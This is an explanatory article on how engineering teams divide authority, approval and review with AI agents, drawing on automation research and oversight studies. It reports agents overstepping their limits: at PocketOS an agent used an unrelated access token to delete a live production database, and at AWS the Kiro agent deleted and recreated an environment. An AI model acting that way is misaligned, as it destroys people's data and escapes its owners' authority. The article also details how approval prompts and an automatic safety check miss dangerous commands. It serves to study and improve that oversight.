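# Engineers working with AI agents: escalation, feedback, transparency and trust

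## What it means for engineers to work with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, for example by editing code, running a simulation, searching a maintenance database or placing an order. Engineering teams now give agents parts of their work, but the engineers remain responsible for the result. Someone therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take alone, when a person must agree first, how doubtful cases reach someone able to judge them, and what an engineer can find out afterwards. Pilots, ship's officers and control-room operators faced similar questions long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from research on their work.

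Most current agents have a large language model at their centre. On its own, the model serves as an assistant. An engineer asks why a pump might vibrate, reads the answer and carries out any next steps. The assistant becomes an agent when the model has access to the sensor data and the work-order system, and software feeds the result of each step back to it until the task ends. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) lists planning, tool use, execution and iterative refinement among the capabilities that distinguish agents from assistants. Many products can work as either.

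Agents also differ from conventional automation because they choose their steps as they work, and may choose different ones for the same request on another day. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs motors, valves and conveyors, can also act with nobody watching, for example by shutting down a machine. But it follows steps that an engineer fixed in advance and could test, reading its inputs, running its program and setting its outputs many times a second.

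### Three settings

In software development, an agent can take a bug report, search the code, write a change, run the tests and submit the result to a colleague. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a systematic review, found that agents were most mature in testing, deployment and software maintenance, and were still mostly academic prototypes in requirements analysis and design. The review attributes the gap to how easily the output can be checked. Tests give a clear pass or fail, and an agent can use a failure to try again, but engineers have no such test for whether a requirement captures what the customer wanted. The field moves quickly and published research lags behind practice, but practitioners' accounts fit the pattern. None of the 12 companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied reported production agents that build complete software from a high-level intent.

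Engineers in product development use analysis to predict how a part or process will behave before anyone makes it. An agent might set up and run a stress simulation of a bracket, read off the peak stress and thicken the weak corner. Checking this work is harder than checking software because a simulation can finish without an error message and still be wrong, for example if somebody fixed the bracket to the wall in the wrong place. *AgentAM* (2026), which presents an agent for tuning a metal 3D-printing process, lists reported applications in mechanical design, geometric modelling and planning manufacturing steps from drawings, though such a list is weak evidence of daily use. It also cites interviews with more than 30 companies in which reliability, verification and auditability ranked ahead of model capability as requirements for adoption. It adds that existing benchmarks for language models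 in manufacturing mostly test domain knowledge. They don't show how reliably an agent uses an engineer's tools, which a design office would want to know.

Robot programming falls between software and physical engineering because the code moves machinery. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) is a case study of four developers at AKE Technologies, a small automation firm, who solved robot-programming tasks with and without an agent. The researchers chose to study a small group in depth and do not claim that the results generalize statistically.

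In industrial plants, agents work mostly on maintenance, scheduling and advice to operators. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes their present role as coordination, helping to decide what needs attention, which technician to send, which part the job requires and when a person should look at a recommendation. Controllers and safety systems still run the machines. The article is journalism and doesn't report how many plants use agents this way, but research on direct control of machinery is consistent with it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped make the 48,276 individual judgements, which the researchers validated against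 those of experts.

### A pump, and how much an agent may do to it

In an invented example, an AI agent monitors bearing vibration in a pump that supplies cooling water to a chemical process. When the vibration rises, the agent compares the readings with the pump's history, looks up the last repair and makes a diagnosis. It can order an inspection on its own. It can also propose a lower speed, which eases the load on a worn bearing but reduces the flow of cooling water, so an operator has to approve the change. Only the operators and a conventional protection system can stop the pump, because the process overheats without water.

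The standard way to describe such a division of work is a ten-step scale of automation that comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A paraphrase of the scale follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
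| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

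Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is away from the screen, a level 5 agent leaves the pump's speed unchanged and a level 6 agent changes it.

The pump example also shows that a single level may not describe all of an agent's actions. Ordering an inspection is at level 7, provided the agent always tells the operators afterwards. Changing the speed is at level 5, and stopping the pump is at level 1. Describing the whole agent as level 5 would be accurate only for changing the speed.

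*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses a related difficulty by splitting work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. At the pump, the agent gathers the readings alone and analyses them almost alone, but it only recommends a speed and acts after the operator approves. Heavy automation of the early functions can shape a decision that formally remains human. If the screen shows the agent's diagnosis without the raw vibration curve, the operator decides freely, but on information the agent has selected. The paper offers the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and stresses that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

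Researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people alert. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that tested various levels in a dynamic control task. The rationale was that an operator who stays involved understands the situation better and copes better when the automation fails. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, accept his point that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions differ from real-life observations. Levels are therefore useful for recording who does what, but they don't replace watching how a particular crew works with a particular agent.

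### In the loop, on the loop

Engineers often describe a person's role as "in the loop", meaning the person takes part in the agent's work, or "on the loop", meaning the person supervises and can step in. These terms are fine for a first sorting, but they don't work as a specification because people use them for quite different designs.

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) uses "in the loop" narrowly, for an agent that works alone until it meets something beyond its ability and then calls a person. But the research it surveys also uses the term for a software framework in which an engineer works with planning and coding agents over several stages, and for a help desk whose staff label data in return for better suggestions. A requirement for a "human in the loop" would permit all three arrangements.

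Wulf and colleagues propose a taxonomy of six modes, from passive assistance to full automation. It distinguishes mandatory approval of the agent's proposal, a human task built into the workflow, a call for help that the agent initiates, and intervention at a supervisor's discretion. Two of their examples resemble the pump case. In one, from the software company ServiceNow, a monitoring system detects a machine fault and opens an incident, and the workflow waits until a manager approves sending a technician. In the other, from Microsoft's field-service product, sensors pick up rising vibration, and the system creates the work order, schedules the technician and orders the parts without human oversight. The first is classed as "human in the process" and the second as "human out of the loop", although a technician still goes to the machine in both. Wulf and colleagues worked from vendors' public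 documents and demonstrations, so the examples reflect how vendors present these products and are not evidence of how well they perform in a plant.

The six modes leave some decisions to the designer, and two systems in the same mode can make opposite choices. The designer must decide whether an order waits, lapses or goes to a deputy if the manager who must approve the visit is asleep. The designer must also decide whether the person can cancel the parts after the order has gone out, and whether the screen shows the vibration data or only a request to confirm.

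### Approval, review, escalation and interruption

Four terms do better, because each one fixes who starts the contact between person and agent, and when.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | When | At the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A standing rule, under which the agent must submit its proposal | Before the action, every time | The operator accepts or refuses the lower speed |
| Review | The person who will accept or use the work | After the agent finishes, before anyone uses the result | An engineer checks the agent's written diagnosis before planners schedule a repair |
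| Escalation | The agent, or a rule around it | When a case calls for a person's decision | Two sensors on one bearing disagree, and the agent passes the question to a vibration specialist |
| Interruption | A person | At any moment while the agent works | An operator halts the agent as it orders a third inspection for vibration that comes from building work next door |

Approval and escalation are the easiest pair to confuse, since both can end with a person saying yes. In the case of the two sensors that disagree, the agent escalates the question of which one to believe, and the specialist answers that the higher reading is sound. The agent proposes a lower speed only after getting this answer, and the proposal goes to the operator for approval as usual. If the design had approval alone, the agent would have had to turn its doubt into a proposal, and the operator would have had to approve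 or reject it without being told that the sensors disagreed.

Each arrangement also depends on something that can fail. Approval depends on the operator checking before agreeing, and review depends on a reader who can tell good work from bad. Escalation by the agent depends on it recognising its own limits. Interruption requires somebody to be watching and to have enough time to act. An operator may have hours to cancel an inspection but only moments to stop a change of speed.

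### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

What people do with these powers depends in part on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a goal in an uncertain situation where the person stands to lose something. An operator trusts the pump agent if she feels confident that it can recognise a worn bearing. Reliance is a behaviour, such as approving the agent's lower speed without opening the vibration curve.

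Trust and reliance don't always match. An operator who trusts the agent may still check the curve because the plant's procedure requires it, and one who doubts the agent may click yes because three other alarms are ringing. Lee and See list workload, lack of time and self-confidence among the factors that can keep people from acting on their attitudes. A log of approvals therefore measures reliance, and engineers can't infer trust directly from it.

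Overreliance means following the agent when it is wrong. For example, the agent mistakes a loose sensor for a worn bearing, and the operator agrees to slow the pump unnecessarily. Parasuraman and Riley called this "misuse" in 1997. Rejecting automation that would have helped is called "disuse". Lee and See describe a real case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

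Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. An engineer's trust can be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks. If the pump agent is right about worn bearings 95 times in 100 and about misaligned shafts 60 times in 100, an engineer who trusts both diagnoses equally will check too many of the first kind and too few of the second. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity, meaning that the engineer does not adjust their trust for each of the agent's functions.

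A miss is a harmful case that a person or agent lets through, as when a bearing is failing and the agent orders no inspection. A false alarm is a harmless case that gets stopped or flagged, as when the agent sends a crew to a healthy pump. Human reviewers make both errors too, by accepting a faulty code change or rejecting a sound one. A more sensitive alarm threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose vibration rises 1,000 times a year at a site, and only 10 of the rises come from a real fault. An agent that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest will order 108 inspections, 99 of them unnecessary. The maintenance crew will find a fault on about one visit in twelve, and may well start to give the agent's orders low priority.

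## Who may decide, and who answers for the result

When an operator changes the speed of a cooling-water pump by hand, she has the right to set the speed, the control system accepts her command, and she must explain herself if the process overheats. When an agent is added, decision authority, permission and responsibility may no longer sit with the same person. Decision authority is the right to decide on the organisation's behalf. Permission is what the system lets a person or an agent do, through accounts, access tokens and network connections. Responsibility is the duty to answer for a result by explaining it, putting it right and sometimes bearing a penalty.

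Suppose a contractor connects the pump agent through a maintenance account that can also write speed settings to the controller. The agent now has permission to change the speed, although the plant's rules reserve that decision for the operator. On the night shift, an operator may have the authority to halt the agent but no login for the server it runs on. The engineer named on the project may have to explain a change she didn't make and couldn't have prevented.

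Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, similarly distinguish carrying out work from accepting the risk that remains afterwards. In their example, an order system uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that lapse without payment, and the team wants a separate "expired" status. Agents can quickly add the new status throughout the code, tests and documentation, but somebody still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the order has expired, and to accept the consequences.

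Wang and Liu argue that counting approvals or listing who can change the code doesn't show who holds that authority. Several people may have to click "approve" even though one manager can overrule them all. A safety officer has authority of her own if nobody can normally waive her refusal. For the pump, one would ask whether the plant manager can overrule the process-safety engineer on the minimum flow of cooling water. The framework is a theory that still needs testing in real organisations, but it is worth asking who can overrule whom in any approval procedure.

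### Writing authority down

A team can begin by listing what the agent could do and asking, for each action, whether someone could reverse it before it causes harm and what the worst plausible result would be. Deleting a draft may be irreversible but harmless. A speed change takes seconds to reverse, but the process may have overheated by then.

The team then names an owner for each class of action, either a person or a role on shift, who decides how far the agent may go. It gives the agent only the access the work requires and states where the agent must wait for an answer. For the invented pump, the result might look like this.

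| Action | Undoing it | Worst plausible result | Owner | Agent's access | Where the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor data and repair history | Nothing to undo | A wrong diagnosis | Reliability engineer | Read only | Nowhere |
| Order an inspection | Easy until the crew sets out | A wasted visit | Maintenance planner | Can create inspection orders, at most two a week for this pump | Before a third order in a week |
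| Lower the speed | Takes seconds, but heat may already have built up | The process overheats | Operator on shift | Can send a setting only with the operator's approval attached, and never below the minimum flow | Before every change |
| Stop the pump | Restarting may come too late | Loss of cooling | Operator on shift | None | Does not arise |

The plant enforces the rest of the table through the access column. An instruction never to stop the pump works only if the model follows it, but an agent whose account has no stop command can't stop the pump, whether or not it follows the instruction.

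Limits on single actions aren't always enough. If the operator lets the agent reduce the speed by up to 2 per cent at a time on its own, ten reductions in a row could cut it by about 18 per cent, so the limit has to cover the total as well. An action's class can also depend on circumstances, since a reduction that is harmless while the process idles may be dangerous at full load. Somebody also has to revise the table whenever the agent gets a new tool.

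### Roles from process records

Writing such rules by hand takes time, and a software project's history already shows who does what. In *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) tried to derive agents' roles from that history. They used a log of 21,488 events covering eight years of Commitizen, an open-source project. Their software sorted the 589 accounts into eight roles, such as feature developer and technical writer, by what each had mostly done. It then extracted the typical order of activities and any rules the sequences followed. Language models turned the results into written descriptions and working agents.

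Ten students, teaching assistants and doctoral researchers at one university rated the descriptions of four agents on a five-point scale. They were not practising engineers, and they never saw the agents run. They gave a median rating of 4 for how clearly the descriptions explained which inputs the agents needed and which tasks they would do, but only 2 for how clearly they explained when an agent could act alone and when it had to wait for a person. The technical writer agent's description scored lowest on this last question, at 1.5. Bala and colleagues suggest that readers couldn't tell whether the agent would publish changes to the documentation or only draft them.

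The opinions of ten readers are weak evidence about engineers on a live project, but the gap is to be expected. A repository log shows that somebody closed an issue or changed some code, but not whether they were allowed to or whom they asked first. Most roles also had only one kind of activity in the log, so the search for rules produced informative results for just two of the eight. The agent for incoming issues was instructed not to close an issue without strong evidence that someone had resolved it, but the description didn't name anyone to judge the evidence. A team can take a first list of tasks from its records, but it has to decide for itself where agents must wait.

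### Dividing an engineering analysis

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) proposes dividing product development work between an agent, established software tools and an engineer. The agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the incoming data and works out which steps to run. The tools, which the company has already verified, do the engineering calculations. The engineer reviews the plan, supervises the work and signs off the result.

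They tried this at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components that also employs Pradas-Gómez. The task was to prepare the loads for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure after a neighbouring part of the engine had changed. The new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

- The file had a different format.
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- Some points on the structure had new names.
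- The engine manufacturer wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04.

The format and the names would have made a conventional script, or the analysis after it, fail visibly. The units and the correction factor are more dangerous because the analysis could have finished with a wrong answer.

One engineer, who was used to agents, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps and checked the script and output files at the end. A second, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and inspected each result before continuing. Both got the same output. The researchers also ran the agent ten times on the same task, and all ten runs passed. Their reference answer was the first engineer's agent-assisted result, after a company expert had checked it independently.

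The trial's ten passes in ten runs support only a success rate of at least 74 per cent on this one task, with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*, and for ten runs that chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.74. By the same calculation, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues find that supporting a rate of 90 per cent requires 29 consecutive passes, and 99 per cent requires 299. They nevertheless recommend ten or more for deployment, and a higher number for critical tasks, because the engineer still reviews the outputs. Their recommendation therefore depends heavily on that review.

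The verified tool's result also depends on the agent's work, because the agent wrote the script that converted the units and applied the correction factor. If a script passes on forces in pounds and the tool treats them as newtons, the answer will be wrong even though the tool works correctly. The engineer therefore can't rely on the tool alone and has to check the script before signing off.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect agents to take over the skilled handling of file formats and interfaces, while engineers continue to judge whether a result makes physical sense. They worry that companies will stop paying to develop that judgement, and that supervising agents all day will exhaust people. They also had to add steps to the company's written procedure that experienced engineers already knew. The study covered two engineers, one model and one task based on text and data, so it can't show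 how the approach would work elsewhere.

### Responsibility without control

An engineer's signature makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but blaming that person may not be fair. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, argues that responsibility is fair and effective only when control matches it. A developer who can't realistically inspect an agent's many steps may become what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who takes the blame when a wider system fails.

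1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an agent's action only if that person could control it.
2. Control requires knowledge of what the agent is about to do, time to react and a working way to stop it.
3. Engineers who supervise agents often lack at least one of these.
4. So it is often unfair to hold them responsible.

The first premise is too strong. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but she chose to drive tired. Similarly, an engineer may give an agent a powerful account and leave it unattended. She controlled the delegation, and she can answer for it to the extent that she could have foreseen what might follow. The premise also fits blame better than other kinds of responsibility. A team leader may owe customers an explanation and a repair for a defect even if nobody is to blame for it.

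It is fairer to judge supervisors by what a careful person in their position would have found out than to expect them to know every step, which would make supervision impossible. Suppose an operator approved a lower speed based on an agent's diagnosis, without knowing that the sensor was loose. She could have known if the vibration curve was one click away and she didn't open it, but not if the screen showed only the diagnosis.

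Time is easier to test, because a team can count the requests each reviewer receives. If an agent sends 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, its reviewer has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. Reviewers may miss errors even with plenty of time, but at that rate they can hardly look at each request. Designers can also give people more time, for example by delaying a deletion for two days so that the owner can object.

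An operator who has a stop button but expects a reprimand for every needless halt has little freedom to use it. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for example if it has removed an old configuration but not yet installed the new one. Melo therefore asks that developers be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as interrupt them, and warns that formal checkpoints can be too rushed or poorly supported to give anyone control.

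The third premise is a claim about workplaces, and it will be true of only some teams. In the aerospace trial, both engineers could read the files and had time to check them.

One may also object that responsibility belongs with the company rather than with individual engineers. The company chose the agent, its default access, the staffing and the deadlines. It can also compensate customers and change the arrangement, which an individual engineer usually can't. This is a strong objection, but organisations act through people, and if everyone answers for the pump agent together, nobody in particular has a reason to notice that its access has grown. Naming owners helps, provided they have the authority and budget to change things. The company can then answer to outsiders for the damage, while its employees answer for the decisions they controlled.

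### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. Customers were using the database at the time. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing. It met a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

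The agent's access allowed it to delete the volume, but nobody had authorized it to do so. Crane says PocketOS had configured explicit safety rules for the agent, but that such rules are only advisory. He wants the token system and the software that handles destructive commands to enforce them. He also says that PocketOS created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning of what else the token could do.

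Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had complained that every token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both have a point. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but apart from a separate arrangement for third-party apps, he describes none limited to one kind of action, such as changing domains. A token for the staging environment would have protected the production data, but one for managing the domains of live services might not have.

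PocketOS could have learned from Railway's documentation that such a deletion was final. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a loss on 13 April, a Railway employee pointed out that the documentation described deletion by direct command as permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through Railway's dashboard. But even a careful reader could not have learned from that passage that a token for domains could trigger a permanent deletion.

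During the nine seconds, nobody at PocketOS knew what was happening or could have stopped it. The firm had some control beforehand, since it kept the token in a file the agent could read. Railway had more, because it designed the tokens and made the deletion immediate. Crane also blames Cursor, whose advertised protections against destructive commands didn't prevent this one, though his account of Cursor is one side of a dispute. It would be hard to justify holding whichever engineer started the task solely responsible.

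Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered the database, according to both companies in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also extended its 48-hour recovery period to deletions by direct command, so a deletion made with the same token and command can now be undone within that time. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) links this change to the incident.

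### The AWS outage

The second case, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what to call the cause. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported for the *Financial Times* on a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service customers use to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

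Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. It also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees described at least two outages, but Amazon first said the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

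Both accounts of what happened in December can be true. Excess permission explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to, and Amazon's statement doesn't include a denial that it made that choice. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but might not have. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures, and it sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and the company's post-mortem is internal, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

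Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, along with staff training. This remedy is more informative than the label, because changing the organisation's arrangements would be an odd response if one engineer's slip explained everything.

A later case at Amazon's retail business shows the opposite arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported on a series of incidents there, and Amazon said only one of them involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, the engineer decided and the agent only advised. To judge the engineer fairly, one would need to know whether the screen showed where the advice came from and how old the page was.

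### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers many of the same points for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The article doesn't list time to react separately, though oversight that comes too late is hardly effective. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

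These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Ordinary coding agents like those at PocketOS and AWS would probably fall outside both groups. Whether the pump agent falls within either would depend on its exact function and on whether it counts as a safety component.

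*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) gives more specific advice for plants. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this non-binding guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in other countries. The agencies advise operators to learn the risks of AI, have a good reason for using it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They leave responsibility for functional safety with people, and say that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these environments.

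They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. Most of the pump agent's work fits that advice, because the agent can read a copy of the vibration data and send inspection orders to the maintenance system. Lowering the pump's speed is harder to fit, since the command has to go back to the controller. A cautious plant might let the agent recommend a speed and have the operator enter it by hand.

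## Approval before an action and review after it

Approval before an action can prevent irreversible harm. Review afterward lets the engineer judge the finished work as a whole, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting or sending something.

The argument for approval is that a person will refuse a harmful action if she sees it before the agent acts, understands what it would do, and is free to refuse. Nearly all the evidence on whether this works comes from software, where coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

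### Seeing and understanding the request

Coding agents usually ask for approval through a permission prompt, which shows the proposed command and lets the developer allow or refuse it. Many developers have reduced these prompts or turned them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

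Developers who do see the prompts don't always read them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission. Respondents could choose more than one answer; about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

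*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't show how often unattended agents do damage.

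Engineers can read an approval prompt and still not know what the action will do. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what products show users when asking for approval. Users get the most information when they approve a plan or a file edit that shows the old and new text. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

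If the agent at PocketOS had asked for approval before it deleted the storage volume, the prompt would probably have shown a deletion command and an identifier. To refuse for the right reason, a developer would have needed to know that the volume held live customer data and that the deletion could not be undone.

### What a refusal achieves

A developer can always click "no", but that can mean finding another way or doing the job by hand, while clicking "yes" takes a moment and lets the work continue. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

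The scope of a developer's refusal may also be unclear. Another interviewee turned down several requests from an agent while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

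The same problem could arise with the pump. An operator might refuse a 10 per cent cut in speed because the process is already running hot. If the agent assumes that only the size of the cut was wrong, it may propose 8 per cent instead. The operator meant that nobody should reduce the flow until the process cools, but she couldn't tell the agent this because the screen had only two buttons.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

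Even a person who sees the request, understands it and is free to refuse may not be paying attention. Anthropic published an experiment that tested this in August 2026, when it announced that many users of its coding agent, Claude Code, would start in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI model replaces most permission prompts by checking proposed actions and blocking those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed, and after repeated blocks the system goes back to asking a person.

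Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the work as a coding study and did it in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

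The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
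| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, calls approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to them. But testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the decline could be because those who met the command late were hastier from the start.

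Anthropic also takes the approval rate in ordinary use as a sign of inattention. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in March. On its own, this rate is very weak evidence of inattention, because if 995 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of them. The planted command is much better evidence because it should have been rejected.

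The experiment measured misses but not false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The March post gives a false-alarm rate for the automatic check. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they resembled those the company had used to develop the check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly having to confirm actions wears people out and that the check is better. But he notes that it still missed 11 per cent, and he wants more independent confirmation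 of the result. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Some independent evidence is more favourable to human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60 per cent of the 7, doing at least as well as an automatic reviewer, which stopped about 54 per cent.

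One likely reason for the gap between 60 and 13.6 per cent is that Yan's participants often met unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People who have seen 50 harmless requests expect the next to be harmless too. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and kinds of harm, so rarity is only a plausible explanation. But engineers' daily work is much more like Anthropic's test, since they would soon stop using an agent that misbehaved on 7 of every 18 actions.

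A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group stopped only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. Rules set in advance protect people only if they are willing to choose "never", and this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That left most decisions to the moment of action, when they said yes.

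The testers' situation could have affected the result in either direction. They had nothing of their own to lose and may not have known the code, which would make a dangerous command easier to miss. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6 per cent can't serve as an estimate for an operator who has run the same pump for ten years and sees two proposals a week, because her position is too different.

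The automatic check did worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which agents had gone beyond what its employees wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Employees had already caught and refused some of the 52 actions themselves. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to the check was arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it.

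Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious unintended harm, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Some press summaries give the mistaken impression that these percentages apply to all sessions.

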